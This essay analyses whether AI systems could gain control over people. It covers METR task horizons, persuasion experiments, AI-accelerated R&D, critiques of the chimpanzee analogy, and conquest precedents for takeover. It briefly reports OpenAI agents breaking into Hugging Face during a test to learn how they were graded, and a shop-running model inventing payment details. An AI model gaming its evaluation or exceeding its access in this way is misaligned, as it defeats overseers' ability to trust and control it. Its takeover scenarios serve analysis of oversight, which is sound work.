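The time people need to check results also limits how much work AI agents can complete. A person who spends half an hour on each result can check only 16 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are waiting. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if machines do nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets only ten times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company still considers it possible that firms of 100 people will do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That could happen only if each person checked very little of what her agents did, so she would rarely correct them even though she still directed them.

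Copies of an AI system on a server cannot lift a patient or mend a roof, however many there are. They can instruct people or robots to do physical work, but the supply of people and robots then limits how much gets done.

AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In a poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This preference doesn't show that the newest model could do the engineer's job on its own.

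### When copies make the same mistake

Copies of an AI system tend to share its weaknesses, so adding more copies may not help with a task the first one cannot do. METR found that among software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would fail all six runs on only one task in 64, far fewer than the third that GPT-5 always failed. On those tasks, a thousand copies of GPT-5 would probably all have failed.

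Copies of an AI system are less useful for checking each other's work when they share blind spots. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw one time in ten, all three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. Using a rival company's model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Part of the reason may be that models from different developers are trained on much of the same text.

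Copies of a model share its mistakes, which could make an economy that relies on them harder to control. If one model approved most loans or routed most freight, the same mistake could occur throughout the economy on the same day, and copies asked to find the fault might miss it. Copies at rival firms could also act like a single party without communicating, because they have the same habits. Copies can communicate too, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

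### How long a task an AI system can complete

The abilities that matter in a contest over control are carrying out long plans, changing people's minds, predicting events and running organisations. A system that was better than people at these could overcome their resistance, or everybody could prefer to put it in charge. Being better only at tasks such as chess or spelling would not give it control.

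METR measures something close to the ability to carry out plans. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent can keep running.

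Horizons have grown very fast. They also depend heavily on how much failure one accepts, as METR's data in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* show:

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

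Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 within a few months, but its 80% horizon was only 21 minutes longer. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain because the tests contained few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecast was much too low. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts at "at least" 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

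Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task gets ten times as long. He found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI systems than 30-minute tasks. Progress from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than progress from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the rapid early gains weaker evidence about the future than they look on the graph, but the fast growth since then took place in a range where difficulty does rise by almost the same amount with each tenfold increase.

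*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new measurements that METR published in November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easy when a computer can check a program or a proof but hard when nobody will know for a year whether a plan was good.

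### What happens on real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, citing differences that METR itself lists. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Managing a company or competing for control routinely involves other agents, scarce resources, severe penalties for mistakes, and results that a computer can't score, so the objection is more damaging here than it would be to a claim about programming.

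AI companies have now published figures from their own work. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, these show that AI systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes or less at OpenAI, and about nine minutes or less at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reports because he allowed for unclear assignments and faulty tools. He calculates that the usual extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and that the gap is growing.

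The conflict is much smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their horizon on real research is probably between two and three hours. METR's figures suggest at least 16 hours. But METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam also mentions an estimate that someone who knows it well may need as little as a tenth of the time. A task that METR rates at 16 hours could then take an OpenAI researcher two hours. Familiarity might therefore explain most of the gap at 50%, but not the 33-fold gap at 80%.

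The rest may depend on the kind of task. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch a run and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If agents fail at some kinds of work even when the tasks are short, they can do fairly well on average on long tasks and still be unreliable on short ones. People call this unevenness the "jagged frontier".

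Naam's figures are strong evidence that agents can't yet run a research department unsupervised, but weaker evidence about the coming decade. The success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, although the company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Naam's 16-minute figure and OpenAI's success rates both show that agents still need supervision, but the argument about control is mostly about what people will do when agents seem to need less of it.

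Agents and people can also be compared by cost. METR let six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had been competing since 2024, and allowed each up to $10,000 per run. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each one-percent improvement, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and that the spending level above which a human became better value ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Agents were good value only for small improvements. The volunteers had already made about 77 improvements, so few easy ones were left for any newcomer, human or AI.

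### Changing people's minds

The evidence that AI systems outperform people is strongest for persuasion. This matters for control because a system that can persuade people doesn't need to overpower them, and it could persuade even those whose job is to check it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

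In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

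The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and AI moved it by almost 13. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

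The AI's advantage came mostly from quantity. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while an AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false. The AI outproduced people more than it outthought them, though the distinction may not matter to the person it is talking to. Limiting the length and speed of AI replies may therefore be a practical defence.

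When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This fading is a serious limitation for winning an election next year, but much less of one for getting a manager to approve a contract this afternoon. The participants were also paid strangers who had agreed to a long conversation. A suspicious official, who could end it at any time, might be harder to persuade.

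### Forecasting and running an organisation

An AI system that could predict people's decisions would have time to prepare for them, including any decision to switch it off. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a test called ForecastBench to compare how well language models and people predict future events. The score is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, adjusted for question difficulty, so lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best language model. It calculated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

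That result is a year old, and the superforecasters may have lost their lead by now. Beating them would give an AI system only a limited advantage, because much of the future depends on chance events that no amount of thinking can predict. Even a forecaster who knows everything about a fair coin will be wrong about half the time. AI systems probably gain more from being able to make thousands of fairly good forecasts a minute, which no team of people can do.

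Running an organisation combines all of these abilities, and there is little evidence about how well AI can do it. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model manage a small shop in its office. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the model sometimes invented the account customers should pay into. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up their cost, and told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models had made far fewer losses in a second trial. Selling snacks to friendly colleagues who enjoy tricking the model is a poor guide to whether AI could manage a factory or a ministry. But the model failed at remembering and checking facts, which newer models do better, and there is no obvious reason why AI could not manage organisations once those problems are solved.

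### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

How soon AI systems outthink people depends partly on whether they help to build their successors. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for a report published on 5 November 2026. It found that the company's models had been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true, one would expect progress to have sped up by much more than a factor of two, unless something other than the employees' work was holding it back.

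METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version, including the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to trust METR's estimate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that appears to attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR did rule out one such input, faster growth in the computing power used for training.

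OpenAI's own figures show a milder change. On its internal version of an index of AI capabilities, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the best models since late 2024. People still come up with most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with an AI agent, and one said the agent had supplied key insights. Another thought he was still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

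According to METR, human researchers remain in control of development at Anthropic. Doubling the speed of development does not change that, but it gives them less time to use their control. If each model helps build the next one sooner, people have fewer months to find a model's flaws before its successor depends on its work.

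## How people facing AI differ from chimpanzees facing people

Unlike chimpanzees, people can read, pass laws, run machines and worry about the danger in advance, so they will not be in quite the same position even if AI systems come to outnumber and outthink them. Critics of the chimpanzee analogy each argue that a different advantage makes it misleading. An advantage matters for control only if it helps people direct, correct or stop AI systems, and several help with one of these but barely with the others.

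### Steps that happen only once

One objection to the analogy is that humans differ from chimpanzees largely in having abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely, and an ability can be gained for the first time only once. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, gives two examples, symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language, while humans can describe the history of life or the motion of the planets. An AI system could improve on human physics, but people can already predict where the planets will be, so the improvement would be small compared with going from no physics to some.

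Vinding concludes that people could understand a superior intelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to a claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, but that a mind that can, and that knows a good deal about minds in general, can understand much about more capable minds. Vinding also quotes Ramez Naam on an extreme case, a computer built around a star. Physics limits how much such a machine could compute and how fast it could exchange messages with another star, and we can use game theory to predict something about how the programs inside it would compete.

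Recent studies of chimpanzee culture show that "nothing" is an exaggeration. A more serious problem is that people may be unable to name the next such step in advance, just as chimpanzees could not have named language. Being able to copy exactly everything a system has learned may turn out to be such a step.

Vinding also attacks the picture of a scale of intelligence on which the village idiot and Einstein stand close together, with AI far above both. His evidence is chess, where players have Elo ratings. If two players' ratings differ by d points, then

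expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. The human range then covers roughly 2,600 points, with only about 700 above it. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. The ceiling may be higher than Vinding supposes, because the best programs already have ratings around 3600 on lists that compare them with each other.

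If human ability ranges as widely in other fields, AI systems may take a long time to cross that range, and people could watch them do it. But a gap that is small next to the range of human ability can still decide nearly every game. With a difference of 718 points, the Elo formula implies that Carlsen would score about 1.6 points in a hundred games against a perfect opponent. Carlsen can decline the match or unplug the computer, and the dispute about control is largely about whether people will still be able to refuse or shut down AI systems.

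### Whether understanding in outline is enough

People can know a computer's physical limits without knowing what it is doing at a given moment. To correct a system, someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out which change would fix it, and make that change before the harm is done. A general understanding of the system helps with noticing the problem but not much with finding the fix. For example, a patient who has read about chemotherapy knows that the drugs kill dividing cells, but she still can't tell her oncologist that the dose is a fifth too high.

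She needs to know less than this to stop the treatment, only that she is getting worse and that the drugs may be the reason. She may need to know even less to direct it, since she can say she would rather have six good months than twelve bad ones and leave the rest to the oncologist. So the advantage Vinding describes protects the ability to direct and stop better than the ability to correct. It is still a large advantage over chimpanzees, which cannot find out that a government has granted a logging concession, let alone object to it.

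People might understand AI systems in finer detail if they could see how the systems reason. An article in the magazine Persuasion claims that AI systems are more transparent than older software, because a user can open a chatbot's "thinking" display and read how it interprets her request. But the writer Robert Wright told Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that people can understand a traditional program by reading it, and that modern AI did not turn out that way. Wright's view is stronger. The display is worth reading, but it is more text from the same network rather than a record of the network's computation, and it may leave out whatever actually led to the answer.

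People can sometimes check an AI system's results without following its reasoning, just as they can check a finished sudoku without knowing how it was solved. This works when people can tell a bad result from a good one at the time. With a pension plan, for example, they may not be able to for thirty years.

Vinding says that none of this justifies complacency. He mainly disputes the idea that a single system could suddenly take over, and people's foresight should help a lot against that danger. Chimpanzees had no warning about humans and could not have acted on one. People have been discussing the danger from machines since Butler's letter of 1863, and they can build safeguards before they need them. Foresight is less reliable protection against a gradual loss of control, because a manager can understand what she is handing over and still hand it over.

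### From doing a task well to holding power

Calling AI "smarter" than people may combine several claims that need separate evidence. Mike Brock (2026) argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* that the comparison never specifies which abilities would put people in the gorilla's place. Even serious definitions of intelligence differ. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, while Bostrom means something closer to skill in finding means to an end. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brock thinks this may be a useful target for a company selling automation, but that it does not explain what intelligence is.

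None of these definitions mentions power. Brock does not number the missing steps, but his complaint implies a list like this one:

1. The system does well on the tasks that people have tested.
2. It also does well on unfamiliar tasks.
3. It can combine tasks into a plan, and change the plan when something goes wrong.
4. It works towards a result that nobody asked for, or carries on after people tell it to stop.
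5. It has the means to act, such as money, accounts, machines or people who follow its suggestions.
6. It prevails when people use their own means against it.

The evidence is weaker for claims further down the list. Test scores directly support only the claim about tested tasks. AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks, which is evidence that they are getting better at planning, at least in software. There is now some evidence of unrequested behaviour too, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) that such agents have been bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Nobody has yet seen an AI system overcome determined human resistance.

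Brock also distinguishes a goal in the engineer's sense from the experience of having one. A system may choose actions that lead to an outcome without caring about it, and resisting interruption doesn't prove that it fears death. He is right, but the person trying to interrupt it has the same problem either way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this reply in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win and dismiss the question as one about the word's definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer matters for prediction. This is partly right, since someone who thought Stockfish loved winning might wrongly expect it to cheat at other games. But researchers can test how a system behaves in new situations without first settling whether it is conscious.

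The economic version of the argument doesn't require AI systems to take every step themselves. Firms may give them the means, such as accounts, contracts and staff. If nobody resists, the systems don't have to prevail over anyone, and their aims may be exactly the ones people gave them. Brock's objection is therefore strong against anyone who infers a violent takeover from a high test score, but against gradual disempowerment it mainly shows that the missing evidence should come from the behaviour of firms and governments.

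### People with AI tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that what matters is power rather than intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and technology, and AI adds to both. They therefore deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI. On this view, a fair version of the analogy would let the chimpanzees use human technology.

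*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) compares AI systems with people who have AI tools. An AI system that made pictures on its own would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an image generator. Grace lists three advantages an independent system might still have: there may be no tool with the same abilities, the system can consider its final goal in every part of the work, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. Someone who multiplies easily in her head will do it in the supermarket, where other people wouldn't bother with a calculator. When buying a house, though, the extra effort of using a calculator hardly matters. If Grace is right, people with tools should compete best with AI systems on large, slow decisions, which are the ones that determine an economy's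 goals.

The case for people working with AI is weakest on what the person adds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, because extreme speed seldom matters and much of the world is too random for anyone to predict well. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

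*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes both, although it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle the question about persuasion, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a tiny sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that a test with a £20 bonus revealed little about whether AI could talk people into something dangerous. Their prediction about forecasting is more likely to fail, because language models may already have caught up with the best human forecasters. It will have failed if models clearly outperform teams of forecasters who have their own tools.

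The sharpest reply, from a commenter under Grace's essay, is that if an AI system is better than a person, two AI systems working together should beat a person working with one. The person becomes a "third wheel" who slows the other two down. This assumes that AI is better at everything the person does in the partnership, including deciding what is worth doing, which is hardly a matter of skill. But it seems about right for the work of correcting AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person who has to approve every action either rubber-stamps them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them.

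*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an executive has far more power than her predecessors, in the sense of being able to change the world around her, though she may exercise it mostly by signing documents.

### Permission to hold power

Kapoor says in a podcast summarised by the Carnegie Endowment that even capable AI systems have real power only if people and institutions make choices that give it to them. Grace similarly argues that people's power depends on whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them and count them as citizens. People may refuse all of this to AI systems. If the systems' owners collect the wages, the systems have much less opportunity to build up power of their own.

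Brilliance doesn't make up for the lack of an organisation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. Grace points out that it remained a huge undertaking even after the mathematician John von Neumann joined. She also finds that high intelligence brings people only moderate rewards. An IQ of 130 is associated with very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra earnings.

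The ability to decide what AI systems are permitted to do is probably the most important way people differ from chimpanzees, which never had a say in whether humans could own land. It also helps with all three powers, since an institution that grants money or authority can set conditions, change them and take the grant back. But people have to keep using this ability, and the economic argument predicts that they will give the permissions away one at a time because refusing loses them business. AI systems that only advise may not need formal permissions at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large gap because few organisations fear falling behind a rival as much as armies do.

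Narayanan thinks there will be time to get this right. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than months or years. But he and Kapoor have become less confident about how people will use the time. In their essay on the loss-of-control incidents, they admit that they relied too heavily on companies to take basic precautions, paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing models rather than selling them, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They say that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and that OpenAI didn't use them.

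They remain cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep pace if companies invest in them and the law makes companies liable for what their agents do. They also claim a success for their framework, because the misbehaviour came to light early and caused a public outcry. That is fair, but in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had expected most of the pressure to control AI to come from market forces, reasoning that poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. OpenAI had as much expertise as any company and much to lose, and it still skipped available precautions. In the prediction's defence, this was a test and not a product, so there were no customers to complain.

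### What an analogy can establish

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the economics of AI, objects to arguing about AI risk by analogy at all. He thinks people choose an analogy for the feeling it evokes and then treat it as a model of how AI works. When Ajeya Cotra passed on a comparison between training an AI system and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may tear its keeper's face off when it grows up, Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever instead.

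Corporations are another possible comparison. Grace rewrites the standard argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI system", and most of it still works. Corporations pursue goals that are not quite those of humanity, can do things far beyond any individual, and seek power. They cause real trouble, but hardly anyone expects them to end the world. Defenders of the original argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report a crime. Grace accepts that AI systems may differ from corporations in a way that matters, but then the argument has to include that difference and cannot rest on greater capability alone.

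An analogy can show that an outcome is possible. The chimpanzee case is a counterexample to the claim that a more capable group can never gain control over a less capable one. Showing how likely the outcome is requires either many comparable cases, chosen without regard to how they ended, or an account of what causes the outcome and evidence that the cause is present, and the chimpanzee case provides neither. Someone looking for an example of domination will find chimpanzees whether domination follows in nine cases out of ten or only one. Suppose the chance of finding such an example is 99% if domination is the rule and 95% if it is the exception. By Bayes' rule, finding one multiplies the odds that domination is the rule by 99/95, an increase of about 4%.

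Barnett wants people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. He expects AI systems to arise within human society, where people shape them to do human jobs and inspect them as they work, and he calls this a straightforward extension of current trends. A defender of analogies can reply that choosing which trends to extend also requires judging which parts of the past the future will resemble. An analogy at least makes the comparison explicit, so others can criticize it. Barnett's picture is much friendlier than the chimpanzee analogy, but it shares a premise with the economic version of the argument, which also starts with numerous AI systems that are everywhere and do every kind of work.

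### How small a gap can be enough

The history of conquest offers evidence on whether a modest advantage is enough to gain control. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three men who took control of far larger populations within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, facing an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, fled when the capital rebelled, and came back with allies who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He kidnapped the emperor at what was supposed to be a peaceful meeting and later ruled through puppet rulers.

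Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although he usually had only about a thousand European soldiers and his opponents had more cannons in some battles. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but this overstates his success, because he failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, that year.

Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders won these victories partly because they were better at strategy and diplomacy, since they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. An AI system might likewise need only a moderate lead and no new physical technology. It could advise one human faction, help that faction defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler of the winners.

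The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors win. According to a Macmillan history textbook, smallpox did as much as military strength to help Cortés take the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. This is reasonable, but it leaves Afonso as the only one of the three whose victories were not helped by an epidemic. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, historians attribute the conquest to a combination of boldness, guns, horses and divisions among the conquered.

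Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, also denies that he picked only the winners, but some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the troops sent to arrest Cortés, took another expedition to Florida in 1528. Of the 300 or so men he marched inland, only four made it back to Spanish territory. Small bands seldom conquer countries today, perhaps because powerful states would punish them, as a commenter under the essay suggests. So the conquests show that a small gap can be enough when the weaker side is divided and nobody else will intervene, but not how often it is enough.

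Grace and Young read this history more hopefully, pointing out that most colonised countries regained their independence. In Kokotajlo's cases, though, independence came centuries after the people who lost control had died. Mexico became independent in 1821, three centuries after the Aztec capital fell, and the people who took over were mostly of Spanish descent. Afonso captured Goa in 1510, and Portugal held it until India sent in troops in 1961.

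Many colonial rulers also depended on the people they ruled. Britain governed India largely through Indian soldiers and clerks, so Indians could make British rule unworkable by withdrawing their cooperation. Chimpanzees have no such power over humans, but people have it over AI systems as long as those systems depend on human work. If that dependence ends, the hopeful reading is much weaker.

People might also hope that AI systems will keep each other in check, but competition among these systems may not protect them. The science writer Matt Ridley told a London conference, as Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley* reports, that the world will get an ecosystem of competing AI systems, none of which can dominate, just as no predator dominates in nature. But the Spanish conquered Mexico and Peru even though Cortés had to defeat other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest and Pizarro's side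 fought a civil war. Competition between species did not stop humans from dominating the rest, either. And even if no AI system dominates the others, people may have no say in what the competitors do.

The table applies these comparisons to the three parts of control.

| How people differ from chimpanzees | Directing | Correcting | Stopping | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They understand AI systems in outline | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Bad results being visible in time |
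| They can foresee the danger | Helps | Helps | Helps most | Acting before they depend on the systems |
| They can use AI tools themselves | Helps | Helps in part | Helps a little | People still judging the advice they get |
| Their institutions can refuse AI systems money, property and authority | Helps | Helps | Helps | People being willing to bear the cost of refusing |
| AI systems still depend on human work | Helps | Helps | Helps | How long the dependence lasts |
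| The more capable side consists of many competing systems | Doubtful | Helps if one system exposes another's faults | Doubtful | The systems not sharing the same faults or siding together |

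## How economic decisions pass to AI systems

The argument's third premise is that competition will lead people to hand most economic activity to AI systems. People can refuse to give these systems money and authority, so the premise depends on what firms do when they lose business by refusing. It also depends on what counts as delegation, which here means handing a decision to an AI system, whether or not a person still formally approves it. A manager's signature on an order therefore does not show that she made the decision.

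### One purchase at four stages

Suppose the purchasing manager at a furniture maker has always compared timber suppliers herself. She could hand this work over to an AI system in four stages: advice, approval, sampling and results.

At the advice stage, an AI system ranks the suppliers and a firm's buyer picks one. She can still direct, correct and stop the purchase, because she says what the firm needs, can overrule the ranking, and places the order herself. But she sees only the suppliers the system lists. If she always takes its first choice, the system is in practice already making the decision.

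At the approval stage, the system writes the order and she clicks to send it. She still sets the terms and can stop any order, but whether she can correct one depends on how much of it she reads. She can check each price against the market when there are ten orders a day, but 300 orders would leave her 96 seconds for each, even if she did nothing else for eight hours.

At the sampling stage, the system sends the orders itself and she checks some of them afterwards. Suppose she checks 15 of the 300 orders each day, and 1% of orders contain a mistake. Her chance of seeing at least one mistake on any day is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. Over 20 working days she checks 300 orders, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. She will therefore probably find a common fault within a month and can correct the instructions that caused it. She will probably miss a mistake that happens only once,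 however expensive it is, because each order has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked. She can suspend the system, but she can't recall timber already on a lorry.

At the results stage, nobody looks at the orders. Managers see only what the firm spent on timber and how often it arrived late. They can set a target, such as spending 5% less, but the system might meet it by buying from a supplier that logs illegally, and managers can't correct a practice they don't know about. They can stop the system only if somebody at the firm still knows how to buy timber. The power to set targets is the last one they lose, so they may well feel in charge even though they couldn't explain any of the orders.

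### What moves a firm from one stage to the next

The plainest pressure is cost. Suppose the system writes an order for 10 cents, and the manager, whose time costs $60 an hour, takes three minutes to check it. Her check costs $3, about 97% of the total. It is worth paying for only if

error rate × share of errors she catches × average loss per error > cost of the check

If an AI system makes errors in 4% of orders, a human checker catches half of them and an error costs $400 on average, then checking an order saves the firm an average of $8. If the check costs $5, the firm gains $3. With a better system that makes errors in only 1% of orders, the same check saves $2, so the firm gains by dropping it. A firm may therefore stop checking because the system has improved. This is sensible for the firm, but its calculation leaves out losses to other people and, because it uses an average of past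 errors, disasters that have not happened yet.

Speed adds to the pressure on firms to hand decisions to AI systems. If a supplier offers a discount to the first buyer who accepts, a firm whose manager must approve the order will lose to one whose system replies within a second. Automated trading is already too fast for a person to approve each trade.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how these pressures could build on each other. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect competitors to outpace any firm that refuses to let AI guide its decisions. Once AI-run operations set the pace, the remaining firms need more AI to keep up. For example, if every timber supplier's system changed its prices each minute, a human buyer could not finish reading the price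 list before it was out of date. People then lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. The result is gradual disempowerment through "small, apparently sensible decisions". The paper gives no data for this sequence, so it is a prediction based on incentives.

Hendrycks has also argued that natural selection would push in the same direction even if no manager intended it. AI systems vary, and firms copy the ones that do well and drop the others, so traits that help a system win business will spread. One such trait is needing little supervision. Another may be having loose rules, since a system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. Strict rules and careful checks could become rare even if the firms that insist on them never change their minds,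 because those firms may lose customers.

Selection of this kind can be slow. If business at firms that delegate heavily grows by a fraction a more each year than business at cautious firms, then

ratio of delegating to cautious business after t years = starting ratio × (1 + a)^t

Firms that delegate decisions to AI systems would need about 48 years to grow from 1% of the market to half of it if they had an advantage of 10% a year, and about 11 years if the advantage were 50%. Delegation can spread much faster through imitation, because a manager who sees a rival cut its costs can copy the rival within months.

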